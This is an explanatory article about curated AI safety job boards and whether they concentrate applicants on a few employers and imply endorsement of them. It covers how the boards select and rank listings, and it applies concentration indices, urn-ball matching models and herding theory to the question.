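# Curated AI safety job boards and the concentration of applicants on few employers

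## What these job boards are and what the concentration claim says

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because a system pursues aims its makers didn't intend or because people misuse it. The work includes experiments on AI models, policy and law, campaigning, operations and fundraising. Many people looking for these jobs use a curated job board, which lists only vacancies its staff have judged worth recommending, whereas a general job site lists whatever employers submit or its software finds. The best-known curated board in the field belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit registered in England and Wales.

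Critics make two claims about these boards. The concentration claim is that the boards send many candidates to the same few companies and nonprofits. The implied endorsement claim is that readers take a listing as approval of the employer or its research agenda, whether or not the board intends this. A research agenda is a programme of work based on a particular view of what makes AI dangerous and what would help.

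### Who employs people in AI safety

The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 were in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy.

These people work for four kinds of employer. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models, have their own safety teams. By the 2025 estimates, Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The nonprofits include METR (31 people), which tests what AI models can do, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40). Government bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff and 25 others, and the European AI Office, with 50. Universities have about 15 research groups, most with ten people or fewer.

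These headcounts are rough. The analyst found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, replied that its count of 10 should be closer to 18. He or she added that counting only self-described AI safety organisations leaves out many academics who do the same work but call it something else. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there should be included.

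### The boards

80,000 Hours describes its job board as a curated list of publicly advertised vacancies that it thinks are particularly promising. The board is for people who want to spend their careers on what the organisation considers the world's most pressing problems, and 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that it would narrow further towards AI. The board may list a role because it helps solve one of those problems directly or because it builds career capital, meaning the skills, experience, connections and credentials that let someone do more good in a later job. A post at a large AI company may therefore appear because of what its holder would learn there, even if the board's staff expect little good from the work itself. The board is in the same team as the organisation's one-to-one advising and headhunting, so 80,000 Hours can steer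 the same person in several ways.

Probably Good, another career-advice organisation, opened a board in May 2024, partly to cover causes that other impact-focused boards treated less thoroughly. It serves people interested in a wide range of such causes, and most of its audience arrives without knowing 80,000 Hours. Probably Good's *Launching a massively improved version of our job board* reported that the board had grown more than fivefold in twelve months and had received well over 100,000 clicks on roles.

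The "EA" in EA Opportunities Board stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where time and money do the most good. Students and young professionals ran the board for years as a list of internships, volunteering and part-time work. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, took it over in early 2025 and began adding full-time roles in April 2026. According to *The EA Opportunities Board now has full time roles*, the board now serves people looking for opportunities across all the movement's causes, and its monthly visitors have grown from about 1,500 to about 7,900 since the start of 2025.

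AISafety.com is a hub of resource lists, including one of jobs, and mainly serves people relatively new to AI safety. A nonprofit with 1.25 salaried employees and more than 30 volunteers runs it on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. Despite the site's name, its *Jobs* page also lists work outside AI safety. In March 2026 it included jobs in malaria research and plant-based meat as well as jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute.

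Newer boards are even smaller operations. One person built AI Safety Careers for job seekers who would otherwise have to search company pages, research groups and general job sites one by one. A copy of the site from spring 2026 listed 504 active roles. That is a large number for a field of 1,100 people, and one sign that the board defines the field broadly. Its builder acknowledged this in *Feedback wanted on a curated AI safety and governance jobs*, which asked readers how to handle borderline posts in compliance, trust and safety, or data platforms. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Jobs USA* describes another board, for people seeking research, policy and security roles at American companies and labs.

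At least one board has closed. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs introductory courses, no longer keeps its own, according to its undated notice *Working on AI Safety*. It recommends the 80,000 Hours board instead, saying that it lists a wider range of opportunities. The courses still send out a newsletter with a selection of openings. Newcomers probably see more employers than the old board showed them, but one organisation now decides which.

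The surviving boards also share listings. Centre for Effective Altruism's *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* states that most of its opportunities come from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, so a role that either of them lists can reach two audiences. Those audiences only partly overlap, since 48% of the Opportunities Board's visitors used no other popular board to find such roles. Advisers also influence which boards people use. An organiser in Cambridge, replying to the announcement of the Opportunities Board, wrote that recommending several boards made one-to-one meetings harder, and wondered why anyone would need more than that one board.

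### Four kinds of concentration

On a job board, concentration is the degree to which a few employers account for most of the listings, clicks, applications or hires. People who argue about the boards do not always say which of these they mean.

Anyone can count listings, since they are public, but interpreting the count requires knowing how many vacancies the employers had. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* takes its roles directly from organisations' own hiring systems to avoid the selection that a curated board introduces, though it covers only 69 roles and keeps Anthropic's separate because most of them are not safety work. Only the board can see clicks on its listings. Applications mostly go through the employer's own system, which the board cannot see, so Probably Good asks employers to add its name to the "where did you hear about this role?" question on their forms.

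Hires are the hardest outcome to trace to a job board. The Centre for Effective Altruism separates hires from traffic in its planning. *Product Lead, Opportunities Board*, its 2026 job advertisement, gives the two big open questions as whether the board can attract enough visitors and whether enough of them will end up in high-impact roles. Hires also come by other routes, such as headhunting, and a candidate found that way may never have opened the job board. According to De Santis, in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, the headhunting team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter.

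Listings, clicks, applications and hires can be distributed very differently across employers. Suppose ten employers each list ten posts, so listings are spread evenly. Readers recognise three of the employers, click mostly on their posts, and send them most of the applications. Each employer then fills its ten posts, so hires are also spread evenly. An even spread of hires therefore does not prove that applications were evenly spread, because an employer cannot hire for more posts than it has. The seven unfamiliar employers had fewer candidates to choose from, but a count of hires would not show this.

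### Measuring it

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index (also the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI). Take each employer's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares more than their proportional weight. If ten employers each receive a tenth of the applications, H is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, the lowest value possible with ten employers. If three of them instead split 80% equally and the other seven split the remaining 20% equally, H rises to about 0.22. Each of the three has a share of about 0.267, and their squares add up to 0.213. Each of the seven has a share of about 0.029, and their squares add up to 0.006. The reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of employers with equal shares that would produce the same H, which is about 4.6 in this case.

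Azar, Marinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration in US labor markets*, computed the index from nearly all online vacancies in the United States in 2016, treating each occupation in each commuting area as one market. On their scale, a market with a single employer scores 10,000 instead of 1. The average market scored 4,378, or 0.44 on the scale above, equivalent to 2.3 recruiting employers. They counted markets above 2,500 as highly concentrated.

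The formula gives quite a different result for technical AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 active staff, whose distribution gives an H of about 0.03, as if 31 equal employers shared them. The three largest employers have a fifth of the total. These figures understate the concentration an applicant faces, because they combine every city and speciality. A person in London who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) has far fewer than 31 places to apply. Headcounts also differ from vacancies, since a fast-growing employer can have a modest share of the staff and a large share of the openings. Still, people already working in the field are fairly widely spread across employers, so if applications turned out to be heavily concentrated, the size of the employers alone would not explain it.

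### The funnel effect

The funnel effect is the change a board causes in H, the concentration index for applications. It equals H with the board minus what H would have been for the same people without it. Nobody observes the second value directly, so a high H alone would not show that a board had caused any of the concentration.

Whether the board concentrates applications depends on how they would have been distributed without it. In the ten-employer example, H is 0.22 with the board. If applicants would otherwise have spread themselves evenly, H would have been 0.10, so the board has raised it by 0.12. If they would instead have known only the famous names and sent 90% of their applications to the same three employers, H would have been 0.27, so the board has lowered it by 0.05. The second case is plausible for newcomers, who may have heard of OpenAI and Anthropic long before they hear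 of a six-person research group.

80,000 Hours warns that its job board may underrepresent new organisations it has not heard of, which would steer readers towards established employers. It warns that the board may also underrepresent larger organisations with too many roles to review, which would have the opposite effect.

A positive funnel effect can occur without any employer losing applicants. For example, ten employers might each have 100 applications before a board brings in 1,000 more, all to three of them, from people who would otherwise have applied nowhere in the field. The index would rise from 0.10 to about 0.16, but the other seven employers would have as many applications as before. Diversion, where a board draws people away from jobs they would otherwise have applied for, is a stronger claim than concentration and needs separate evidence.

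### Implied endorsement

Implied endorsement is the approval of an employer or agenda that readers infer from a listing, whether or not the board intends it. 80,000 Hours disclaims part of this in its published answers, saying that it endorses the role rather than the organisation and that a listing does not mean it thinks the organisation's overall mission is good. The heading on its *Jobs* page, however, describes the roles as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career." One critic, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, objects that a reader can go straight from that wording to an AI company's application page without learning why working there might be a bad idea.

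If a listing is evidence that a role is good, absence from the board must be some evidence that it is not, although the published advice is to treat a listing as a positive signal and absence as a neutral one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 vacancies are excellent, and a board lists 100, of which 60 are excellent. A listed role then has a 60% chance of being excellent and an unlisted one about 16%, compared with 20% across all vacancies. Absence is close to neutral only when the board lists a small share of the good roles, and most readers have no way to know that share. Brenton, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff, wrote in an older forum comment that he shared the worry about people taking the board as representative of good opportunities, since it missed unadvertised roles, many posts at early-stage organisations and jobs that people design for themselves.

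Implied endorsement does not depend on concentration. If a board listed one post at each of a hundred employers and applications spread evenly among them, readers might still conclude that the board approved of every employer listed. Applications could also concentrate without implied endorsement, if readers who think nothing of the board's opinion all click on the listings at the top. Testing for implied endorsement requires finding out what readers believe about the employers, which a concentration measure such as the Herfindahl index does not capture.

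The line between role and organisation is also less firm in practice than the disclaimer suggests. Conor Barnes, who leads the 80,000 Hours board, has written that he judged an organisation as a whole when he read news about Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and took down all its opportunities without announcing it. This single case does not show what readers infer, but a reader who assumed that the employers on the board had passed some kind of test would have been partly right.

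## How a role gets onto a board and where it appears

Staff have to find and approve a vacancy before it appears on the 80,000 Hours board. An ordering rule then determines its position on the page. A vacancy can be missed, rejected or placed low on the page for reasons that have little to do with how good the job is.

### From vacancy to listing

According to the 80,000 Hours job board's FAQ, staff keep a list of organisations and regularly check their vacancy pages. They also learn of roles from outside experts, colleagues in other parts of 80,000 Hours, and people who submit links through a form on the site. Employers on the list therefore have their vacancies considered without doing anything, while other employers depend on someone mentioning them.

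In 2022 the 80,000 Hours job board collected vacancies from hundreds of sources, according to *Open position*, an advertisement for someone to head the board. Each week a curator worked with an outsourced team to assemble the new roles, then emailed them to more than 100,000 newsletter subscribers. The experience that the advertisement described as useful included thinking about which roles to "direct talent towards on the current margin", so 80,000 Hours saw steering people towards particular jobs as part of the work at the time.

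Staff then review each role. If they know the employer and the type of role, they normally spend less than a minute on the details. If they don't know the employer or have doubts about the role, they often take longer and sometimes consult outside experts or colleagues who know the area. 80,000 Hours posts the roles that pass and uses language models to help condense the job descriptions into bullet points.

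Reviewing a role in under a minute is less careless than it sounds, because a reviewer who has seen thirty research posts at one institute already knows what it does. But a detailed job advertisement can run to 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read, so a reviewer who finishes in one minute is probably relying a good deal on the job title and their existing opinion of the employer.

### The two criteria

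Reviewers for the board consider whether a role directly helps with a priority problem and whether it builds career capital, and many roles do both. 80,000 Hours was using these criteria in June 2026, shortly before it narrowed the board's scope towards AI.

Taken literally, the criteria would admit a huge number of jobs, because almost any competent employer teaches its employees something useful. The standard for listing a role therefore depends on how the board's staff compare roles. 80,000 Hours describes a listed role as one that may be among the best opportunities for some of its readers. A role can meet that description if it suits a few people very well, even if most readers should ignore it.

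The board lists many entry-level and junior roles, and those in its "Career development" category, mainly for the career capital they offer. Staff once told a critic that they could not label every role by the reason for listing it, because every role offers some direct impact and some career capital. The board's *Jobs* page now has a filter that excludes career development roles, so staff do separate at least some roles by reason.

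The second criterion could favour well-known employers even if staff applied it perfectly. Career capital includes credentials and connections, and a credential is worth more when future employers recognise the name on it. A researcher at OpenAI and one at a new nonprofit might learn equally much, but the first would still leave with the more useful credential. However, 80,000 Hours notes that promising small organisations often have to build a strong team before they can have much impact, which is a reason to list their jobs before they have achieved anything.

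### Which employers the process suits

80,000 Hours warns that its board may underrepresent roles at new or very large organisations, in problem areas where it has less expertise, and outside the United States and United Kingdom. It lists a fair number of remote jobs open to people anywhere, but it is less able to find and vet vacancies in languages other than English. An AI policy post that a German ministry advertises only in German would therefore be less likely to appear than a similar post in London. 80,000 Hours also cautions that the number of roles in a problem area fluctuates and does not indicate how important it thinks the area is.

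The steps above suggest that its process favours employers it already knows, although it does not claim this. The sourcing step gives the clearest reason. Suppose two employers each advertise ten roles that deserve a listing. Staff regularly check the first employer's vacancy page and see all ten. They do not check the second employer's page, and see only the three roles that readers send in. If staff approve every deserving role they see, the first employer gets ten listings and the second gets three, although nobody has judged the second to be worse.

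The difference in review time could add to this. In an hour, a reviewer can check 60 roles at a minute each, or six at ten minutes each. If there is a backlog, sticking to familiar employers is the fastest way to add good listings, and an unfamiliar employer would have to be much more promising to be worth the extra time.

Familiarity can also hurt an employer's chances. Staff may quickly reject weaker posts from an organisation they know well, but spend longer on posts from an unfamiliar one and perhaps judge them more generously. Large companies may also lose listings if they have too many vacancies for staff to review. Because these effects can favour or disadvantage the same employer, the written procedure alone cannot show which employers gain overall. Approval rates for familiar and unfamiliar employers would help, but the 80,000 Hours FAQ does not include them.

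### How the board orders its listings

Readers can choose between four orders. "Closing" puts the nearest deadlines first. "New" goes strictly by the day of publication, and staff ratings only affect the order of some roles within the same day's batch. "Recent Ranked" and "Ranked" combine the rating with the role's age, using this formula:

score = 1000 × (rating + 1) / dᵏ

Here d is the number of working days since publication, and a higher k makes a role's score fall faster. Because k is 1.8 for Recent Ranked and 1.1 for Ranked, Recent Ranked favours new roles more strongly. Between the first and second working day, a role loses 71% of its score in Recent Ranked and 53% in Ranked.

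The table gives scores for four roles with invented ratings.

| Role | Recent Ranked (k = 1.8) | Ranked (k = 1.1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rated 9, at 4 working days | 825 | 2,176 |
| Rated 1, at 1 working day | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Rated 9, at 20 working days | 46 | 371 |
| Rated 1, at 5 working days | 110 | 341 |

In the first pair, the new role with the low rating comes out on top in Recent Ranked, and the older role with the high rating comes out on top in Ranked. The same happens in the second pair, because what matters is how many times older one role is than the other. A role with rating r₁ and age d₁ ranks above one with rating r₂ and age d₂ as long as

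d₁ / d₂ < ((r₁ + 1) / (r₂ + 1))^(1/k)

For ratings of 9 and 1, the right-hand side is about 2.4 in Recent Ranked and 4.3 in Ranked. Both pairs in the table have an age ratio of 4, which is between those values.

80,000 Hours adapted the formula from an old one used by Hacker News, a technology site where readers' votes move links up the page, so popular links get more readers and then more votes. The job board uses a number set by staff instead of votes, and the formula does not include clicks. A famous employer's role therefore cannot climb simply because many people have clicked on it, which removes one way that attention could lead to more attention.

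Staff ratings strongly affect a role's score, but the FAQ doesn't give the rating scale or the criteria for a high rating. The database field in the formula is called "Daily Ranking", which suggests that staff may compare a role with others published the same day. If so, the same job could get a higher rating in a weak batch than in a strong one. A missing rating presumably counts as zero, giving the role a starting score of 1,000, compared with 10,000 for a role rated 9.

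The age term also affects which employers readers see. An employer that posts a new role every week always has one near the top in the New order, while one that hires once a year appears there for only a few days. AISafety.com's *Jobs* page, which draws on the 80,000 Hours database, also lists the newest roles first. In March 2026 it had 18 roles dated 5 March and 14 dated 6 March, so a role from 4 March already had 32 others above it two days later. Standing invitations to apply that went back to 2020 appeared further down.

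The effect of staff ratings depends on the board's default sort order. 80,000 Hours describes all four orders in its FAQ but doesn't identify the default. If it is New, ratings can only move a role among roles added the same day. If it is Ranked, a good rating can keep a role in front of readers for weeks, which gives staff much more influence over which roles get attention.

The front page offers matches to a reader's background and a personalised chat, so some visitors may not use a common list. People with different skills could then see different roles first, which would tend to spread applications out. But those with similar skills, who are already the most likely to compete with each other, might get the same few suggestions.

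None of the four orders accounts for how many people have already applied. When Probably Good opened its board, a reader asked for this so that candidates could look for neglected jobs. Another reader objected that raw numbers mislead, because a LinkedIn post with 30 applicants may have 25 who lack basic requirements such as a visa, and the count could needlessly deter good candidates. Probably Good thought the idea was interesting but hard to carry out.

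### Highlighted roles

The 80,000 Hours board also has a filter that shows only "highlighted" roles. Its FAQ does not explain how staff choose them. Some years ago, staff told the critic who wanted impact and career capital kept apart that they planned to mark employers that were on their list of top recommendations and let readers filter for them. If the current highlights grew out of that plan, they are partly a judgement on employers, which fits poorly with the rule that a listing endorses the role and not the organisation.

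Probably Good is more open about this. About 20% of the roles on its board pass its filter for highlighted organisations. In a comment on *The EA Opportunities Board now has full time roles*, it described these as roles whose impact it was more confident in, "though never certainty". It had designed the board mainly for people who would also consider the other roles, and it expected that considering them would be the right choice for many of these people. Its reasons included personal fit, how many more people an area can absorb, and counterfactual impact, the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them.

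The last two reasons bear on concentration. If an employer already has a dozen excellent applicants, one more adds little, even if the job is very valuable. A highlight gives readers some information about the value of the work but none about how many others have applied. Readers who filter for highlights will see better jobs on average, and quite possibly jobs with more applicants.

### How the other boards choose

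When Probably Good launched its board, its stated aim was to direct people to opportunities that meet "a high standard of impact". It has since deliberately looked beyond the usual employers. *We're scaling our job board to help people find impactful roles* (October 2025) reported more than 800 roles, about three times the original number. Probably Good gave priority to causes, regions and organisations that it thought effective altruists were overlooking. It still works from a set of employers that it monitors, but it asks readers to suggest additions.

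Probably Good screens vacancies differently from 80,000 Hours. Software collects them, and part-time contractors then decide which ones meet the inclusion criteria, fill in missing details and publish them. In its 2025 advertisement for this work, *Job Board Support Contractor*, Probably Good offered 5 to 15 hours a week and asked for attention to detail and consistency in applying guidelines, but not for knowledge of AI safety or any other cause. Contractors who follow written rules may be less swayed by an employer's reputation than an expert with only a minute to spare. But they are also less likely to notice that an obscure research group is unusually good, unless the guidelines describe what to look for.

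The EA Opportunities Board set out no formal criteria when it announced its full-time roles, though it described Probably Good's definition of impact as broader than its own. Some of the selection happens elsewhere, because 80,000 Hours and Probably Good help supply the full-time roles, and the board includes most of the roles that Probably Good highlights. The board labels its listings by "routes to impact", separating direct impact from skill-building and career capital. An advertisement for a job at 80,000 Hours had both labels, so the distinction is not always informative.

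In the same discussion, 80,000 Hours said that it chooses roles, including those it lists for career capital, on the expectation that transformative AI will arrive in the coming years. It recommended other boards to people who are unsure about that timing, since they would find more variety there. One board could therefore list an entry-level job that another rejects without either having made a mistake, because a job that builds useful skills over eight years is worth less to someone who expects the decisive period to come in three.

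AISafety.com leaves almost all of its job selection to 80,000 Hours. According to *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety*, which announced the site's launch, its jobs list is a filtered, automatically updated part of the 80,000 Hours database, while volunteers regularly check its lists of courses and funders. If 80,000 Hours misses a good role, that role won't appear on AISafety.com either.

This copying weakens the benefit of checking several boards. Suppose two boards each miss 40% of the good roles. If they choose independently, a reader who checks both will miss only 16%. If the second copies the first, the reader still misses 40%, and may also wrongly assume that two sets of experts have approved a role listed on both.

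AI Safety Careers, which gathers roles from many sites, describes its focus as AI safety, governance, responsible AI and frontier labs. Frontier labs are a type of employer, while the other three are subjects, so the board could list a role solely because it is at a frontier AI company. 80,000 Hours at least considers what the particular role would accomplish or teach.

### Who pays for the boards

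In its 2025 contractor advertisement, Probably Good mentioned "a substantial grant from Open Philanthropy", a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Probably Good* cites a 2022 record in the grantmaker's database, so the relationship began before the advertisement. Open Philanthropy has also funded 80,000 Hours and employers it lists, such as the Center for AI Safety. The grantmaker also hires for itself, and a general application to work there has been in the feed behind AISafety.com's *Jobs* page since July 2022.

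The EA Opportunities Board had a similar tie to a funder when students ran it. Its earlier owners received grants from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, according to *The EA Opportunity Board is back*. The fund belongs to EA Funds, whose calls for grant applications also appear on AISafety.com's list. AISafety.com began without such a funder. Its owner, Søren Elverlin, paid the costs himself and accepted no donations, though the site now has money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

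A shared funder is a possible conflict of interest, because a board's staff may hesitate to turn down an employer that their own funder supports. It does not prove favouritism, since a grantmaker and a board that agree about which problems matter will tend to choose the same organisations even if they never speak to each other. A fair test would take employers doing similar work, with and without that funder's support, and compare how many of their vacancies the board had listed.

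Boards also list openings at the organisations that run them, which is a more direct conflict of interest because the same organisation approves the listings and gains from them. The 80,000 Hours feed includes its own vacancies and, since 2020, its career advising service. These listings may well deserve their place.

Funders can influence which employers a board lists even if they have no preference among them. When Probably Good relaunched its board, it asked people to report any job they had found there. It said these reports help it and its funders judge whether the service works, and called them crucial for keeping the board going. Reports of hires are easiest to get for employers that recruit often and attract many candidates. A board that has to show results therefore has some reason to list more of those employers' jobs, whoever funds them.

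## Models of how a shortlist can crowd applicants

A simple economic model treats applicants who don't know where others are applying as balls placed at random in urns, which represent vacancies. Some urns get several balls and others get none, even when there are enough balls for every urn. *Looking into the Black Box* (Petrongolo and Pissarides, 2001) traces the first matching function to this problem. A matching function is a formula for the number of jobs filled, given the numbers of job seekers and vacancies.

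### The urn-ball model

Suppose N people each send one application, and each of them chooses post i with probability pᵢ. The chance that nobody chooses post i is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The expected number of posts with at least one applicant is therefore

R = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

If every employer with an applicant hires one, R is also the expected number of hires.

With 20 applicants and ten equally popular posts, each post has a 12% chance of getting no applicants (0.9²⁰), and R is about 8.8. If three of the posts instead draw 80% of the applicants, those three will almost certainly get someone, but each of the other seven has a 56% chance of getting nobody. R falls to about 6.1, so the same 20 people fill nearly three fewer jobs.

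The loss arises because one applicant is enough to fill a post, so a sixth adds nothing. Moving applicants from a neglected post to a popular one therefore lowers R on average. Without coordinating, applicants can do no better than an even spread, which still leaves about one post in eight empty by chance.

### Crowding and spreading

As with the Herfindahl index, a board can raise or lower R depending on what applicants knew before they saw it. If applicants already know all ten employers and like them equally, a board that features three of them and draws 80% of applications to those three lowers R from 8.8 to 6.1. If applicants at first mainly consider three famous employers, a board that makes the other seven equally visible raises R from 6.1 to 8.8.

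A board can do some good even if applications stay quite concentrated. If nobody had heard of the seven obscure employers, only three posts would get applicants. A board that sent a fifth of the applications to those seven would double the number of posts with applicants.

Applicants may also know the employers but not which of them are hiring. Petrongolo and Pissarides include a version of the model in which workers apply to firms at random and some firms have no vacancy. If 20 people each applied at random to one of 40 employers, ten of which were hiring, they would reach only about four of the ten vacancies. The table compares the cases.

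| How 20 people choose where to apply | Vacancies with an applicant, out of ten |
|---|---:|
| Evenly among the ten vacancies | 8.8 |
| 80% to three vacancies, the rest evenly to seven | 6.1 |
| At random among 40 employers, ten of them hiring | 4.0 |
| Only to three vacancies | 3.0 |

When 80% of applications go to three posts, it takes about 60 people to reach as many posts as 20 people would if they spread their applications evenly. A board that tripled the number of applicants could therefore concentrate them this heavily without leaving more posts empty.

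### When every post has plenty of applicants

With 1,000 applicants for the ten posts, the difference in R disappears. An even spread gives each post about 100 applicants. If three posts draw 80%, they get about 267 each and the other seven get about 29 each, so every employer can still hire someone. Any loss from crowding must then come from who gets hired and how much the hiring costs.

One harm of crowding is hurried screening. An employer with 17 hours to read applications can spend ten minutes on each of 100, but less than four minutes on each of 267. Quick reading favours people with credentials that a recruiter recognises at a glance, so an unusual candidate may lose out to a conventional one.

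Crowding also distributes talent poorly among employers. If all the employers would rank the applicants in the same order, and people choose where to apply without regard to their own rank, the best of n applicants will be, on average, at about the n/(n + 1) point of that ranking. This puts the best of 29 at roughly the 97th percentile, the best of 100 at the 99th and the best of 267 at the 99.6th. Compared with an even spread, the three popular employers gain about half a percentile point each and the other seven lose more than two. If the popular employers only have time to read 100 applications, they gain nothing. One more applicant improves the expected hire nearly 80 times as much at an employer with 29 applicants as at one with 267. A loss of two percentile points may hardly matter for a routine job, but it could matter a great deal in research if the best people get much more done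 than the merely good.

Crowding wastes applicants' time when employers respond to it by adding hiring stages. If the three popular employers gave all their applicants a four-hour work test, 800 people would spend 3,200 hours competing for three jobs. If everyone applies once and employers read only the application forms, crowding wastes no extra time, because ten people get jobs and 990 do not, however the applications are spread.

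A post can attract many applications and still have no suitable candidate. Petrongolo and Pissarides allow for this with a fraction K, the share of workers who could do a randomly chosen job. If K is one in 50, the 1,000 applicants behave much like the original 20. An even spread of applications fills about 8.6 posts, and the concentrated one fills about 6.0. So an employer with 29 applications may fail to hire while another turns away several people who could have done its job.

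### Several applications and choosy employers

Most job seekers apply for more than one post, which softens the effect of crowding. Angelis and Bramoullé (2026), in *The Matching Function*, model a large market where each employer makes one offer and anyone with several offers picks one at random. The share of posts filled is

q = (1 − e^(−θ(1 − m))) / θ

where θ is the number of posts per applicant and m is the share of posts that get no applications.

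In a market with two applicants per post, sending one application each on average, the formula gives 70% of posts filled if applications are spread evenly and 52% if 30% of the posts draw 80% of the applications. With five applications each, the figures are 79% and 76%. Most of the gap closes because nearly every post now gets at least one applicant. About a fifth of the posts still stay empty even with an even spread, because several employers choose the same person. Real employers often turn to their second choice, so the model probably exaggerates this problem.

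Angelis and Bramoullé also prove that, in general, employers fill a smaller share of their posts when applicants are spread less evenly across vacancies, with the average number per vacancy unchanged. In some of the cases they analyse, the average job seeker's chance of a job rises and then falls as applications increase, because a few people send more and more of them. A board that made applying easier mainly for its keenest readers could have this effect.

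In Angelis and Bramoullé's model, each application is independent of the others, although people who read the same list may apply to the same set of jobs. They expect such overlap to make coordination failures worse, but they have not modelled it. They also leave out general differences in ability, so no applicant in the model is every employer's first choice.

Petrongolo and Pissarides describe a variant by Blanchard and Diamond in which employers always prefer one group of applicants to another. Suppose ten of the 20 applicants in the original example are experienced, ten are newcomers, and employers prefer the experienced ones. If applications are spread evenly, about 6.5 experienced people and 2.3 newcomers find jobs. If three posts draw 80% of applications, the numbers fall to 4.6 and 1.4. The number of newcomers hired falls by a larger proportion because they get only the jobs that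 no experienced person has applied for.

Petrongolo and Pissarides call the basic urn-ball formula "too naive" to describe real labour markets, partly because it predicts spells of unemployment that are too short when jobs are scarce. The model is more useful for showing the direction of a job board's effect than for predicting how many jobs will stay unfilled.

### If applicants respond to the competition

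In the urn-ball example, people keep crowding into the three popular posts however poor their chances are. With 20 applicants, someone who applies to one of these posts has a 19% chance of getting it, compared with 77% for one of the other seven. An applicant who knew these odds would prefer a popular post only if they valued it about four times as highly as one of the others.

In what economists call directed search, people choose where to apply by looking at the terms on offer. VoxChina's *I Still Haven’t Found What I’m Looking For* contrasts this with random search, where workers and employers meet by chance and better terms don't attract more applicants. Suppose all 20 applicants know the odds and value the popular jobs twice as highly as the others. They will shift towards the neglected posts until both kinds are equally worth applying to. The three popular posts' share of applications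 then falls from 80% to about 53%, and the number of posts that get an applicant rises from 6.1 to about 8.2.

*Directed Search and Competitive Search Equilibrium*, a survey by Wright, Kircher and colleagues (2021), reports that markets of this kind are often efficient, mainly because prices reflect both what is being sold and how long it takes to get it. In a job market, an employer that struggles to attract people can offer more pay, and applicants can weigh pay against their chances of being hired. The argument is weaker for a job board that lists salaries but not the number of applicants. People can guess that a famous employer has many applicants, but they may not know whether their odds are one in 20 or one in 300. A small nonprofit may also be unable to raise its pay.

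Personal recommendations don't prevent crowding by themselves. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) points out that software that ranks vacancies separately for each person may send many people to the same one. Avoiding this means planning all the recommendations together and limiting how often each vacancy can appear. *ReCon* (Mashayekhi and Lijffijt, 2023) presents a recommender that balances a vacancy's appeal to each job seeker against recommending vacancies evenly. It did well on both counts in tests on two job-market datasets, though such tests cannot show whether more people would have been hired.

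The problem also occurs outside job markets. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), a paper on applications to New York high schools, cites work by Neilson that found that information and recommendation tools caused congestion in Chile's school choice system. The personal matches on the 80,000 Hours board may need a similar limit.

### Information cascades

The urn-ball model takes the popularity of each post as given. Theories of herding explain how a post could become popular even if most people privately have reason to prefer another.

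Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking A is very slightly more likely to be better. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person sees this, reckons that the first person's hint and her own cancel out, and chooses A because of its slight initial advantage. The third person can't tell from her choice what her hint was, so he is in the same position as she was. All 100 end up at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

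Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. A person is in a cascade if their action no longer depends on their private information. In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p, and if the first two people make the same choice, everyone after them copies it. In a long queue, the chance that people settle on the right choice is

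p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If p is 0.7, a queue ends up right about 75% of the time, while a hundred people who pooled their signals would almost never be wrong.

The most relevant result for job boards is about what Bikhchandani and colleagues call fashion leaders. If the first person to choose is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else should follow. Suppose a board is right 70% of the time about which of two employers is better, and each of its 100 readers would be right 65% of the time on their own. A reader who disagrees with the board still has a 56% chance of being right by following it, so all 100 apply to the employer it favours. Without the board, about 65 would have applied to the better employer and 35 to the other. The board raises each reader's chance of choosing the better employer from 65% to 70%, but it concentrates the applications on one employer, and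 they no longer show what the readers themselves thought.

How much is lost when readers follow the board depends on what they already know. A newcomer who would otherwise have chosen at random loses nothing. Someone who has worked with both employers probably trusts their own judgement more and ignores the board. The loss comes from people in between, such as a student who has heard good things about a small research group but follows the board because they assume its staff know better.

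### How well a job board fits the cascade model

The strict cascade model fits a board's readers poorly because it assumes that people see what others chose before them. Readers of the 80,000 Hours board do not see who else has applied, and clicks do not affect its ranking formula. Readers may still learn from friends or social media where other people are applying, which could start a cascade. The board itself works more like the fashion leader, as a single public signal that arrives before anyone chooses.

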